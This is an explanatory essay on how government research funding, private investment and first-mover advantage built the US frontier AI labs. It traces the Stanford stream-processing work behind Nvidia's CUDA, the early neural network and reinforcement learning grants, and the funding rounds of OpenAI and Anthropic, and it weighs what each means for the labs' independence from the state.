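# How government support, private capital and early leads built the US frontier AI companies

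## What states can do for AI companies, and what independence means

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American-owned. There are three common explanations for how these labs grew so large. The first is support from the US government, which paid for much of the early science and now buys some of the products. The second is private investment. The third is first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit a firm can gain just by entering a market early.

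The explanations also matter for the question of how far the labs can now act against Washington's wishes. Here, independence from national strategy means a company's ability to refuse or depart from what its government wants without losing something it needs to operate.

Industrial policy is government action intended to make particular industries or firms grow. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) stress in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that it always means choosing to promote one activity over another, though officials seldom name the activity they passed over. Industrial policy also usually comes with conditions.

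### What a frontier lab needs

A lab needs research ideas and people trained to use them. It also needs chips, electricity, the capital to pay for both, customers, and permission to sell to them. Governments have some influence over all seven, but much more over some than others.

Ideas are the easiest kind of support for a state to give, but also the hardest to withdraw. Once a method is published, any company can use it, and the agency that funded the work can't stop them. Public money also trains many researchers, but a government keeps some control over the supply of researchers because it can refuse visas. Its control over chips and power is more lasting. It can subsidise chip factories, restrict the trade in chips, and speed up or delay a data centre's building permits and grid connection.

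US federal spending on AI looks small beside the private capital involved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that the US federal government spent a total of $3.3 billion on AI-related contracts in 2022. Anthropic's computing commitment is more than two hundred times that amount, though the two figures measure different things and are four years apart. An AI company's largest supplier can also be private. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary by Cape Fear Advisors that relies on leaked accounts, says that close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

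Commitments of that size make customers more important than they would be to a firm with flexible costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing whatever happens to sales, while its customers can leave at any time. A government can help the company by buying from it or harm it by discouraging others from buying.

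Permission to sell differs from the other things a state can provide, because a lab can't get it from anyone else and the state loses very little by withholding it. A government that contributed almost nothing to a company's growth may still be able to stop its sales.

### The tools of industrial policy

The OECD's *Industrial Policy Handbook*, a guide from the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, separates tools that help firms invest from tools that create demand for what they make, and adds the general conditions of business, such as competition rules and trade policy. In practice the main tools are these:

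- Research funding: the US government supported the university work behind the internet's basic protocols, as even a critic of industrial policy, Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, accepts.
- Subsidies: US states had given Facebook about $785 million, mostly for data centres, by the count in Mazzucato (2022), in *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*.
- Tax relief: from 2008 France gave companies a tax credit at a flat 30% of their research spending.
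- Loans and guarantees: the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $465 million loan to the carmaker Tesla.
- Public ownership: Finland's innovation fund, SITRA, takes equity stakes, that is, part-ownership of companies.
- Purchases: governments bought semiconductors in bulk when the industry was young, which helped to bring costs down.
- Protection from imports: President Reagan shielded American steel, car and motorcycle makers from foreign competition.
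- Infrastructure and training: New Zealand invested in a national aerospace centre to support its space industry.
- Exclusive rights: a 1983 US law gives the maker of a drug for a rare disease seven years without competitors.
- Coordination: the Dutch government brought firms and researchers together in selected "top sectors".

Some of these tools can also hurt companies. A state can stop buying from them, or use its power over trade to impose export controls, which forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology abroad or require a license for it.

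Nobody has a complete figure for what this support costs governments. According to the OECD, grants and tax relief rose from 1.34% of GDP in 2019 to 1.55% in 2023, but the database behind its comparisons covers 20 countries and does not include the United States.

### Who deserves the credit

The best-known case for the state comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*. Mazzucato argues that American agencies did much more than correct market failures, the role textbook economics gives governments. An example of that role is funding basic research, which private firms neglect because they cannot keep all the benefits. The agencies paid along the whole path from laboratory to market: the National Science Foundation (NSF) for basic research, the military research agency DARPA and the National Institutes of Health for applied work, and a small-business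 programme called SBIR for young companies. On her account, the state was an "investor of first resort", and private investors came in only once returns were in clear sight.

Mazzucato has since extended the argument to AI. In the 1970s DARPA funded speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute. The programme produced systems with a vocabulary of a thousand words, decades before anyone sold a voice assistant. In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, Mazzucato (2026) concludes that taxpayers took the early risk, so the public should have a say in what AI is for, and perhaps a share of the proceeds.

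The title refers to her favourite example of a bad bargain. Around 2009 the Department of Energy gave similar guarantees to Tesla and to Solyndra, a solar panel maker. Solyndra went bankrupt and the public bore the loss. Tesla flourished, but the government had no stake in its success because the contract granted it three million Tesla shares only if the company failed to repay. Mazzucato would have given the government the shares if Tesla did repay. She also suggests that public funders keep a small part of the intellectual property they help to create or, in a piece for the LSE, that they make loans whose repayment depends on income. The usual reply is that the state gets its return through taxes, but she answers that the companies in question are good at avoiding them.

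Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi wrote *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) against Mazzucato's argument. In a summary for the American Institute for Economic Research, they object that she treats every link in an invention's history as irreplaceable. Wartime planners made the same mistake when they bombed a French rail junction, supposing that the Germans had no other way to bring up supplies. One of Mazzucato's examples is the touchscreen, which owes something to an NSF scholarship for a doctoral student, Wayne Westerman. The NSF gave out about 2,000 of those a year. In a passage from the book reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), they accuse her of assigning cause "without considering private substitutes as counterfactuals" and compare her reasoning to crediting the search engine to the city that built the road outside Google's office.

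Mingardi had earlier made a statistical version of the point. Government spending in most Western democracies grew from about 10% of GDP to more than 40% over the twentieth century, so almost any invention would have some public money connected to it, whether or not the money made a difference.

This is a good objection, and it shows that a grant somewhere in a technology's past proves little about why a firm succeeded. But a road is a poor analogy for DARPA, because Google could have started on any street. Whether speech recognition had another patron willing to wait decades is a factual question that the joke doesn't settle. McCloskey and Mingardi also call a free society a "powerfully sufficient" condition for innovation without putting that claim to the test they demand of Mazzucato. The historian Price Fishback, whom Mingardi quotes, gives the most careful verdict in the exchange. He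 wrote that the military's role in the early internet was clearly sufficient to develop the technology, and arguably not necessary.

Mingardi also objects that the commercial internet was an accident, since nobody in the Pentagon was trying to create it. That counts against the idea that officials can pick winners, but the money could still have mattered, because an unplanned result can depend on public funding as much as a planned one.

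The dispute over rewards is partly separate from the dispute over who took the risk. Nesta's *Some thoughts on The Entrepreneurial State* argues that focusing on Apple's profits overlooks other rewards that innovation brings. If so, the public may have received a decent return even where the Treasury received nothing and Mazzucato is right about the risk.

### Additionality

The two camps disagree about how much would have happened without the government's support. Economists call the part that would not have happened additionality. The OECD describes two common ways that support falls short of it. A company may take the money and do what it was going to do anyway, which makes the support a windfall. Or public money may displace private money that was ready to go in, which economists call crowding out. Mingardi cites research that found crowding out in SBIR, one of the programmes that Mazzucato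 praises.

The effect of public research funding can depend heavily on who receives it, as the French research credit shows. Evaluations covering 2009 to 2021 found that firms spent at least one extra euro on research for every euro the credit cost the public. The effect was clear among small and medium-sized firms but statistically insignificant among large corporations, probably because a big company can usually pay for a promising project itself. If AI follows this pattern, public money should have mattered most when the field was a few university groups, and should matter least now that single companies raise tens of billions of dollars. This is only a presumption, since large firms also take on projects that no small firm could attempt.

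The OECD calls a project partially additional if it would have gone ahead without support, but later or on a smaller scale. If being early is worth as much in AI as the first-mover theory holds, a three-year delay that would hardly matter in the cement industry could decide which AI company leads.

Additionality also affects what a government can ask for in return. A company with a private offer can turn down public money if the government wants shares or sets conditions. So a government could most easily get Mazzucato's terms when it is the only willing investor.

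The effects of government support are hard to measure because governments choose whom to support for reasons that outsiders can't fully observe. An industry that prospered after receiving help may have prospered because of it, or may have received it because it had good prospects or good lobbyists. Juhász and colleagues show that simple correlations can't distinguish these explanations. Newer studies handle the problem better and are more favorable to industrial policy. They tend to find that it moved resources in the intended direction, sometimes with large long-term effects. These studies mostly cover whole industries, such as textiles and shipbuilding, or national efforts like the space race. A single company has no control group, so the best available evidence is circumstantial: whether private investors were offering similar terms at the time, whether the company had already announced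 the project, and whether comparable firms did the same thing without help.

Failed investments are weaker evidence against government support than they may seem. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government that never backed a failure would be investing too cautiously, and that it should be judged on whether it can stop supporting the companies that fail. The US government was slow to do this with Solyndra. Australia stopped supporting its car industry after a 2014 inquiry found that decades of subsidies had not overcome the industry's high costs, and the remaining manufacturers had closed by 2017.

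### Four parts of independence

How a company grew does not determine how independent it is of the state now. The NSF helped fund the algorithm behind Google's search engine, and by Mazzucato's own account the agency got nothing back. The grant gave the government no hold over Google. A company that grew on private money can also come to depend on something the state controls.

Independence is easier to judge in parts, each of which can be measured at least roughly.

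The most basic part of a lab's independence is how little it relies on inputs the state controls. The measure is which of the lab's seven needs the government could cut off, and how long the lab would take to find a replacement. Using private suppliers does not remove the problem, because a cloud company's data centres also need permits and grid connections, and government pressure on the supplier can affect the lab.

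The share of revenue that comes from the state is a simpler measure, but it can understate how much a company depends on the government's goodwill. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government attitudes might damage its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Companies routinely print warnings about policy, and this one doesn't measure actual losses. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the Pentagon appears in the same list of risks as human extinction. Still, the harm is plausible, because a firm that sells to the government, or hopes to, may avoid a supplier the government dislikes. A lab that gets 2% of its revenue from public contracts could therefore have far more than 2% of its revenue at risk.

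A company's exposure to legal orders depends on what officials may command, how quickly they can do it, and whether a court can stop them. An independent company still has to obey the law, but broad powers are dangerous because officials could use them to punish a company for refusing something the law does not require. Investors had begun to price in this risk by June 2026, when *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut the company down as a problem for its share sale.

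State ownership attracts the most attention, but the size of the stake matters less than the rights attached to the shares. A 10% stake without votes gives the government a claim on profits but little formal say, while a single share with a veto could block a merger. Ownership also gives the state a reason to want the company to do well, so it may regulate the company less strictly.

Strength in one of these parts of independence does not make up for weakness in another. A lab with no state shareholder and hardly any public revenue still has little independence if one government order can halt its sales.

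### The four questions

The same questions apply to each of the ten cases, from the research behind Nvidia's chips to the 2026 proposal for public ownership of the labs:

1. Who paid? Guarantees, tax relief and purchases count as well as cash.
2. What would probably have happened without the state? The answer may be "the same thing, later".
3. What did the state receive in return, whether in money, shares, products or promises?
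4. What power over the company did the state gain, and does it still have that power?

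## The publicly funded research behind neural networks and Nvidia's chips

Most frontier labs train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video game graphics. In 2006 Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most of them, introduced CUDA, a programming system that let people use its chips for other kinds of calculation. Many of the ideas behind CUDA came from Stanford University, where DARPA and the Department of Energy paid for much of the research. Public money also supported the scientists who worked out how to train neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI.

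In *The Origins of GPU Computing*, an article in Communications of the ACM, William Dally and Pat Hanrahan argue that GPU computing grew out of government-funded university research. They led the Stanford work and know the history first-hand, but they also received the grants, and Dally has been Nvidia's chief scientist since 2009. Papers and project pages from the time can be used to check their account, because researchers normally name their funders.

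### Streams and kernels

In the early 2000s, arithmetic units were cheap to make, but moving data across a chip took far more energy than the arithmetic itself. Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues (2003) reported in *Merrimac* that more than 200 arithmetic units would fit on a chip that cost under $100 to make. One operation used about 50 picojoules of energy (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Bringing in its three numbers from the far side of the chip used about 1,000 picojoules, but bringing them from nearby used only 10. A designer could therefore give a processor hundreds of arithmetic units, but most would sit idle unless their data stayed close by.

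Stanford's answer was stream processing. A stream is a long sequence of similar records, such as the pixels of an image, and a kernel is a small program that the chip runs on every record. In an example from *Stream Processor Architecture* (Dally, 2003), the chip works out how far away objects are by comparing two images of the same scene. Kernels filter each image, and then another kernel compares the filtered versions to produce a map of distances. The filtered pixels pass from one kernel to the next without leaving the chip. Many arithmetic units can also work at once, each on a different part of the image.

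Dally's group first built this idea into Imagine, a processor for images, video and other media, with DARPA's support. Kapasi, Rixner and colleagues, who worked on Imagine, explained that rival processors used more chip area and power for each arithmetic unit because they kept sending data through shared storage.

Merrimac, the scientific successor to Imagine, was a design for a supercomputer made of stream processors. Dally and colleagues illustrated the design with a simulation that divides space into a grid. For each cell of the grid, four kernels perform a total of 300 operations. Those operations read or write numbers 900 times in the small registers beside the arithmetic units, but the chip exchanges only 12 numbers with memory. That is 25 operations for every number moved to or from memory, a ratio engineers call arithmetic intensity.

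The team then ran three real scientific programs, including one for the motion of molecules, on a simulated chip. The programs did between 7 and 50 operations per memory reference and reached 18% to 52% of the chip's top speed, which are good results for scientific code. The team estimated that a full-size machine would cost $20 million.

None of the funders listed on the first page of the Merrimac paper was trying to build a neural network. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency funded the work through a programme to develop computer simulations, which the weapons laboratories needed because the United States had stopped testing its bombs. DARPA funded it through two other projects, and some of the students had NSF or Stanford fellowships.

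### From Brook to CUDA

The Stanford researchers wrote a programming language called Brook for Merrimac, and soon found that it could also be used to program GPUs. Hanrahan (2004), in *Stream Programming Environments*, told a workshop that programmable GPUs were roughly equivalent to stream processors. The makers of gaming chips had arrived at a similar design because a game runs the same short calculation on millions of pixels.

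These chips were fast and cheap but awkward to use for anything except graphics. Scientists had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing and shading shapes, as Dally and Keckler describe in a history for Nvidia. Stanford University Graphics Lab's *BrookGPU* describes Brook as an extension of C, a standard programming language. Scientists could instead write ordinary-looking kernels and streams, which Brook's software translated into graphics commands.

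The GPU version of Brook had a different set of funders from Merrimac. The Stanford University Graphics Lab's *Sponsors* page lists DARPA and the Department of Energy, but also IBM, Sony, Nvidia and ATI, Nvidia's main rival in graphics. Ian Buck, the doctoral student who led the work, had a fellowship from Nvidia, so the company was paying for part of this research before it hired him.

Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and developed Brook's approach into CUDA, which the company launched with its G80 chip in 2006. As in Brook, the programmer writes a kernel, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it at once on different pieces of data. But CUDA is less strict, because its kernels can write results anywhere in memory and neighbouring copies can share data while they run, a feature that turned out to be very important for neural networks.

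### Why neural networks suit these chips

Each artificial neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. When a layer of neurons processes many examples together, the calculation amounts to multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers.

If both tables have n rows and n columns, the answer has n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications and n additions. The whole calculation therefore needs about n³ multiply-and-add steps, but it involves only three tables of n² numbers each. When n is 1,000, the chip does a billion steps on three million numbers. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so the arithmetic intensity rises with n.

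Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* works this out for the V100, a chip from 2017. It counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations and assumes each number takes two bytes. The intensity is 2n³ operations divided by 6n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte. The V100 can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so for tables wider than about 417, the chip's arithmetic speed sets the limit rather than its memory speed. At a width of 8,192, the intensity is 2,730 operations per byte, about twenty times the 139 needed to reach that point.

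The intensity also depends on the shape of the tables. If a layer 8,192 wide handles only 128 examples at a time, the intensity falls to 124 and the arithmetic units have to wait for data. With a single example, it is below 1. This is one reason AI companies process examples in large batches.

All of this assumes that the chip fetches each number once and keeps it nearby for reuse. The gaming chips of 2004 couldn't do that well. In *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004) found that even nearly optimal GPU programs for multiplying matrices were much less efficient than programs running on ordinary processors. The chips had plenty of arithmetic units but couldn't supply them with data quickly enough from nearby storage.

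The G80 gave each group of arithmetic units a small memory under the program's control, much like the local storage in Stanford's stream processors. This similarity is some of the best evidence for Dally and Hanrahan's case. Game sales had paid for fast arithmetic but had not yet led to a chip that was good at the main calculation in AI.

### The Navy, the Air Force and the learning algorithms

Neural networks learn through backpropagation, a method for adjusting the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set it out in a technical report, and their better-known article appeared in Nature the next year. The network first computes an answer from its inputs. The method measures the error, E, as half the sum of the squared differences between that answer and the correct one. It then works backwards from the last layer to the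 first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight, w, would change the error. Finally it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. The process repeats until the error stops falling. In their Nature article *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network to recognise whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows.

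Both public and private money paid for this work. In the late 1970s the NSF gave grants to David Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists in San Diego who were studying how people recognise letters. A programme funded by the private Sloan Foundation brought a young British researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, to join them. This history comes from the Golden Goose Award, which honours federally funded research and so has an obvious interest in the public part. But the 1985 report confirms the mixture, crediting the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private charity. Hinton continued the work at Carnegie Mellon University under another Navy contract, recorded in *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986).

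The Navy's money came from its personnel and training research office, and the San Diego group wanted to explain human thought. "I was never thinking about building an AI," McClelland says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. Mingardi points out that governments did not plan the commercial internet, and the Navy did not plan a commercial AI industry either.

The US government also funded research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Harry Klopf, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, believed that brain cells seek rewards, and the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to test the idea. The Air Force supported Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton for five years and asked for little more than a report, according to Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*. The NSF funded later work.

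One of Barto and Sutton's main results was temporal difference learning. When a chess program is rewarded only for winning, it is hard to work out which of its forty moves were good. Their method has the program estimate its chance of winning after every move. If the estimate goes up, the program uses the increase as an immediate reward for the move it just made. Chatbot developers now use reinforcement learning to make answers more helpful, with rewards based on human judgements.

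NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits a series of NSF grants with making Barto's contributions possible. But Barto told Axios (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025) that there were periods without funding because reinforcement learning was out of fashion. Sutton spent nine years at a laboratory of the telephone company GTE and later worked for AT&T, so private firms also supported some of this research while it was unpopular.

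### ImageNet and Toronto

Backpropagation disappointed its inventors for about 25 years because computers were too slow and datasets too small. That changed in 2012, when researchers combined the algorithm with a large set of images and two of Nvidia's gaming cards.

The images came from ImageNet, a database that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began at Princeton. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to collect 500 to 1,000 pictures for each of tens of thousands of concepts. Accounts of who paid for the work differ. NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* states that Li had one of its awards for early-career faculty. Li, however, has said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for, and that it became practical only when she found Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pennies. Both accounts can be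 true if the award supported Li's research more generally. The ImageNet website thanks the NSF, along with Google, Nvidia, the Amazon subsidiary A9, Princeton and Stanford.

The network that made ImageNet famous came from the University of Toronto. Hinton had moved there in 1987, partly because he disliked how much American AI research depended on the military. Canada's federal research council, NSERC, supported his group, and so did CIFAR, a research institute that gets much of its money from Canadian governments. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural networks under Hinton's direction, when few other funders were interested.

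In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. Krizhevsky had written its code in CUDA. AlexNet mislabelled about 15% of the images, compared with about 25% for other systems. Google bought the three researchers' new company the following year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Canadian taxpayers had supported the breakthrough, but its largest commercial rewards went to American companies.

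### How much would have happened anyway

Nvidia would almost certainly have made powerful chips without DARPA. In his 2004 slides, Hanrahan named games and media as the force behind the GPU market. Even the Merrimac paper acknowledged that one of Nvidia's graphics chips already came close to the cheap arithmetic Merrimac's designers wanted, though with less precise numbers. At about the same time, one of Nvidia's gaming cards did over 20 billion multiplications a second, according to an Nvidia programming guide, while a leading Intel processor could in theory do about 6 billion. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) charted how fast graphics chips were outpacing ordinary processors. The trade journalist Randall Newton (2007) attributed the progress to intense competition between Nvidia and ATI.

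People who bought games paid for all this. Nvidia spent more than $500 million on research and development in the year it launched the G80, far more than any university project could have cost. Measured by spending alone, the public contribution to Nvidia's chips was tiny.

The programming system is a harder case. Some company would probably have built something like CUDA without public grants. Nvidia and ATI were both paying for research on Brook, so they could see that it might be valuable, and more than a dozen papers on non-graphics uses of GPUs had appeared by the time Nvidia published its guide. But public grants had already paid for the Imagine and Merrimac projects, where researchers worked out the stream model before any graphics company had a reason to want it. When the companies joined, the project already had a language and trained people.

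The public support therefore made some difference, though nobody can say how much later something like CUDA would have come without it. A delay of three or four years could have left Krizhevsky without CUDA in 2012. It could also have changed which company benefited, because CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, which gave programmers who had learned it a reason to keep buying them.

Public research gave several companies the same chance, but which of them used it depended on private investment. Some of the Stanford researchers formed PeakStream to sell software for the same purpose. AMD, which had bought ATI, supported PeakStream but turned its attention elsewhere, and Google bought the start-up in 2007. According to the IEEE Computer Society's account, Nvidia saw the opportunity and committed to it. Nvidia later included CUDA in its ordinary gaming cards at its own expense, years before CUDA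 had many customers.

It is harder to argue that any single grant was necessary for the algorithms. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in 1986 that David Parker and Yann LeCun, who was working in France, had independently discovered variants of backpropagation. Researchers would very likely have had the method within a year or two even if the Navy had refused to pay. McClelland argues that the San Diego group's real contribution was to demonstrate convincingly what backpropagation could do. That may be right, but someone else could presumably have done that too.

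The many years of support that followed would have been harder to replace. Companies such as AT&T employed neural network researchers, but they could close a laboratory when business was bad. Universities and public research councils kept a small number of people in the field who could train students. Because several governments did this, no single one was indispensable. McCloskey and Mingardi's objection is therefore strong against the claim that a particular US agency created modern AI, but weaker against the claim that public funding as a whole did much to sustain the field.

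The most important later invention was the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Google employed most of the team and paid for the computers. The transformer's central technique, attention, has a partly public origin. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, and NSERC and CIFAR supported their work at the University of Montreal. But by 2017 private companies were willing to fund and publish open-ended AI research themselves. As with the French research credit, public money for AI appears to have made the most difference when the recipients were small.

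### What the government received

The US government received no shares in Nvidia and no royalties from CUDA. It did get published research, free software and trained people, which were also available to anyone else. The Department of Energy also got roughly what it had wanted from Merrimac, which was cheaper scientific computing. In 2012 its Oak Ridge laboratory opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 18,000 Nvidia GPUs. The department paid for those chips as an ordinary customer, but gamers had already covered most of the cost of developing them.

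It is hard to see what better terms DARPA could have obtained, though Mazzucato would probably call this a poor bargain, since Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The agency was funding a university, and nobody knew that a graphics company would be the main beneficiary. A claim on future products might also have discouraged Nvidia from using the research. A small public share in any Stanford patents would have been more realistic, but it would have earned little if companies could write their own software from the published ideas.

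The grants left the government with very little power over the companies. US law lets an agency use inventions from research it has funded and, in some circumstances, require the owner to license them to others. Agencies have rarely tried to require licensing, and that right applies only to specific patents, so it gives them no say in how Nvidia runs its business. The government's main power over Nvidia is its control over chip exports, which it would have even without the grants to Stanford. Funding neural network research gave the government even less power over companies, because anyone can use backpropagation.

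### Public and private spending today

Federal agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research by the middle of the 2020s, according to NITRD, the government's coordinating programme for computing research. OpenAI's reported costs in 2025 were about eleven times as much, so the whole federal AI research budget could not pay for a frontier lab. The comparison overstates the gap in one way, because a large part of OpenAI's costs came from serving its customers, but it also leaves out every other lab and the data centres that the large technology companies are building.

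It could still pay for many doctoral students. A few million dollars a year is enough to support a university group like the ones in San Diego and Toronto, and the frontier labs recruit heavily from such groups. Public grants can also support ideas that the labs consider unpromising, as neural networks themselves were considered for most of their history. Large companies that have invested heavily in one approach may have less reason to look for its replacement.

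That support has become less certain. For the 2026 budget year, the White House proposed cutting the NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while naming AI as a priority within the smaller total. Congress rejected most of the cut. Protecting AI while cutting other fields would be a risky way to fund the next breakthrough, since backpropagation came out of psychology and CUDA out of research on media chips and weapons simulation. A cut would take years to have much effect on the existing labs, mainly by reducing the number of researchers they could hire. It would also affect all of them at once, so it would be of little use to a government that wanted to pressure one company.

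## Who financed OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors gave or promised OpenAI and Anthropic about $345 billion in 2026, more than a hundred times what US federal agencies spend on AI research in a year. Most of it came from technology companies, private investment funds and the public sale of Anthropic's shares. Foreign governments also invested through state-owned funds. Neither lab has reported selling shares to the US federal government.

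### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced that they and other donors had pledged $1 billion, but they gave only a fraction of it. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. This was too little to pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could offer investors a share of its profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed $13 billion by 2023. Some of this was credit that OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's cloud service.

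| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million received | None (nonprofit) | Musk, Altman and other donors |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not disclosed | Microsoft |
| 2021 | $2 billion (press reports) | Not disclosed | Microsoft |
| January 2023 | $10 billion (press reports) | $29 billion (press reports) | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
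| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| November 2026 (unfinished) | At least $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Not disclosed |

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the amounts and valuations for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. These and later valuations include the new money, so investors in the March 2026 round bought about 14% of OpenAI.

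The investors had not yet paid all of the $122 billion, which OpenAI (2026) described as "committed capital". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. But Amazon owes $35 billion of that only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. The three companies account for 90% of the round, and Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI much of what it needs to run its models.

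### Anthropic's investors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first large investors were people interested in the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud, led the second. Amazon and Google began investing in 2023.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
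|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (Series A) | $124 million | Not disclosed | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 (Series B) | $580 million | Not disclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 (Series C) | $450 million | Not disclosed | Spark Capital |
| 2023–2025 | $8 billion in convertible notes | Set by each note | Amazon |
| 2023–2025 | About $3 billion | Not disclosed | Google |
| Early 2024 (Series D) | $750 million (press reports) | $18 billion (press reports) | Menlo Ventures |
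| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 (public offering) | $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion from suppliers | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors |

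Most of these figures come from KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* and the companies' announcements. The Series H total includes $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more and Google up to $40 billion, though much of this is conditional.

Amazon made its early investments through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives those prices as about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. The public paid $83 a share in November 2026, about 40 and 16 times those prices. Because of the notes, Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion while its business was bringing in cash. As Mowshowitz explains, the notes became more valuable as the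 share price rose, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

In its public offering, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so suppliers provided more than a fifth of the money Anthropic raised.

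Anthropic's valuation has grown quickly, but its sales have grown faster. Run-rate revenue, a common measure, projects recent sales over a year. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run-rate at $87 million in January 2024. It was $14 billion when GIC (2026) announced the Series G, so investors paid about 27 times annual sales. By the Series H it had reached $47 billion, and the multiple had fallen to about 21. Investors were therefore paying more each time for a larger business, although 21 times sales is a sensible price only if the growth continues.

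### Why suppliers invest in their customers

Many of the largest deals are circular, with a cloud or chip company investing in a lab that then spends the money on the company's products. The lab gets computing power that it couldn't yet afford from sales alone, and the supplier gets a large customer and a share of the lab's profits. For suppliers that make their own chips, such as Amazon and Google, the lab is also a demanding user that can prove the chips work.

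Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. It had invested about $18 billion by the time of Anthropic's public offering, according to company filings reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, regardless of how much computing it uses. If that spending were spread evenly, at $11 billion a year, Amazon would receive as much as it had invested in about 20 months.

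Amazon's profit from Anthropic is smaller than its sales because it has to build and power the data centres. If it kept 30 cents of every dollar, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first $18 billion that Anthropic spends would give Amazon a profit of $5.4 billion, reducing the net cost of its investment to $12.6 billion. Over the whole contract, Amazon would make $33 billion. It would still own its shares, which were worth about $161 billion at the offering price.

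The same $18 billion covers only 16% of what Anthropic owes Amazon over ten years. Amazon's investment could pay for the first year and a half of the contract, but the other $92 billion has to come from customers or other investors.

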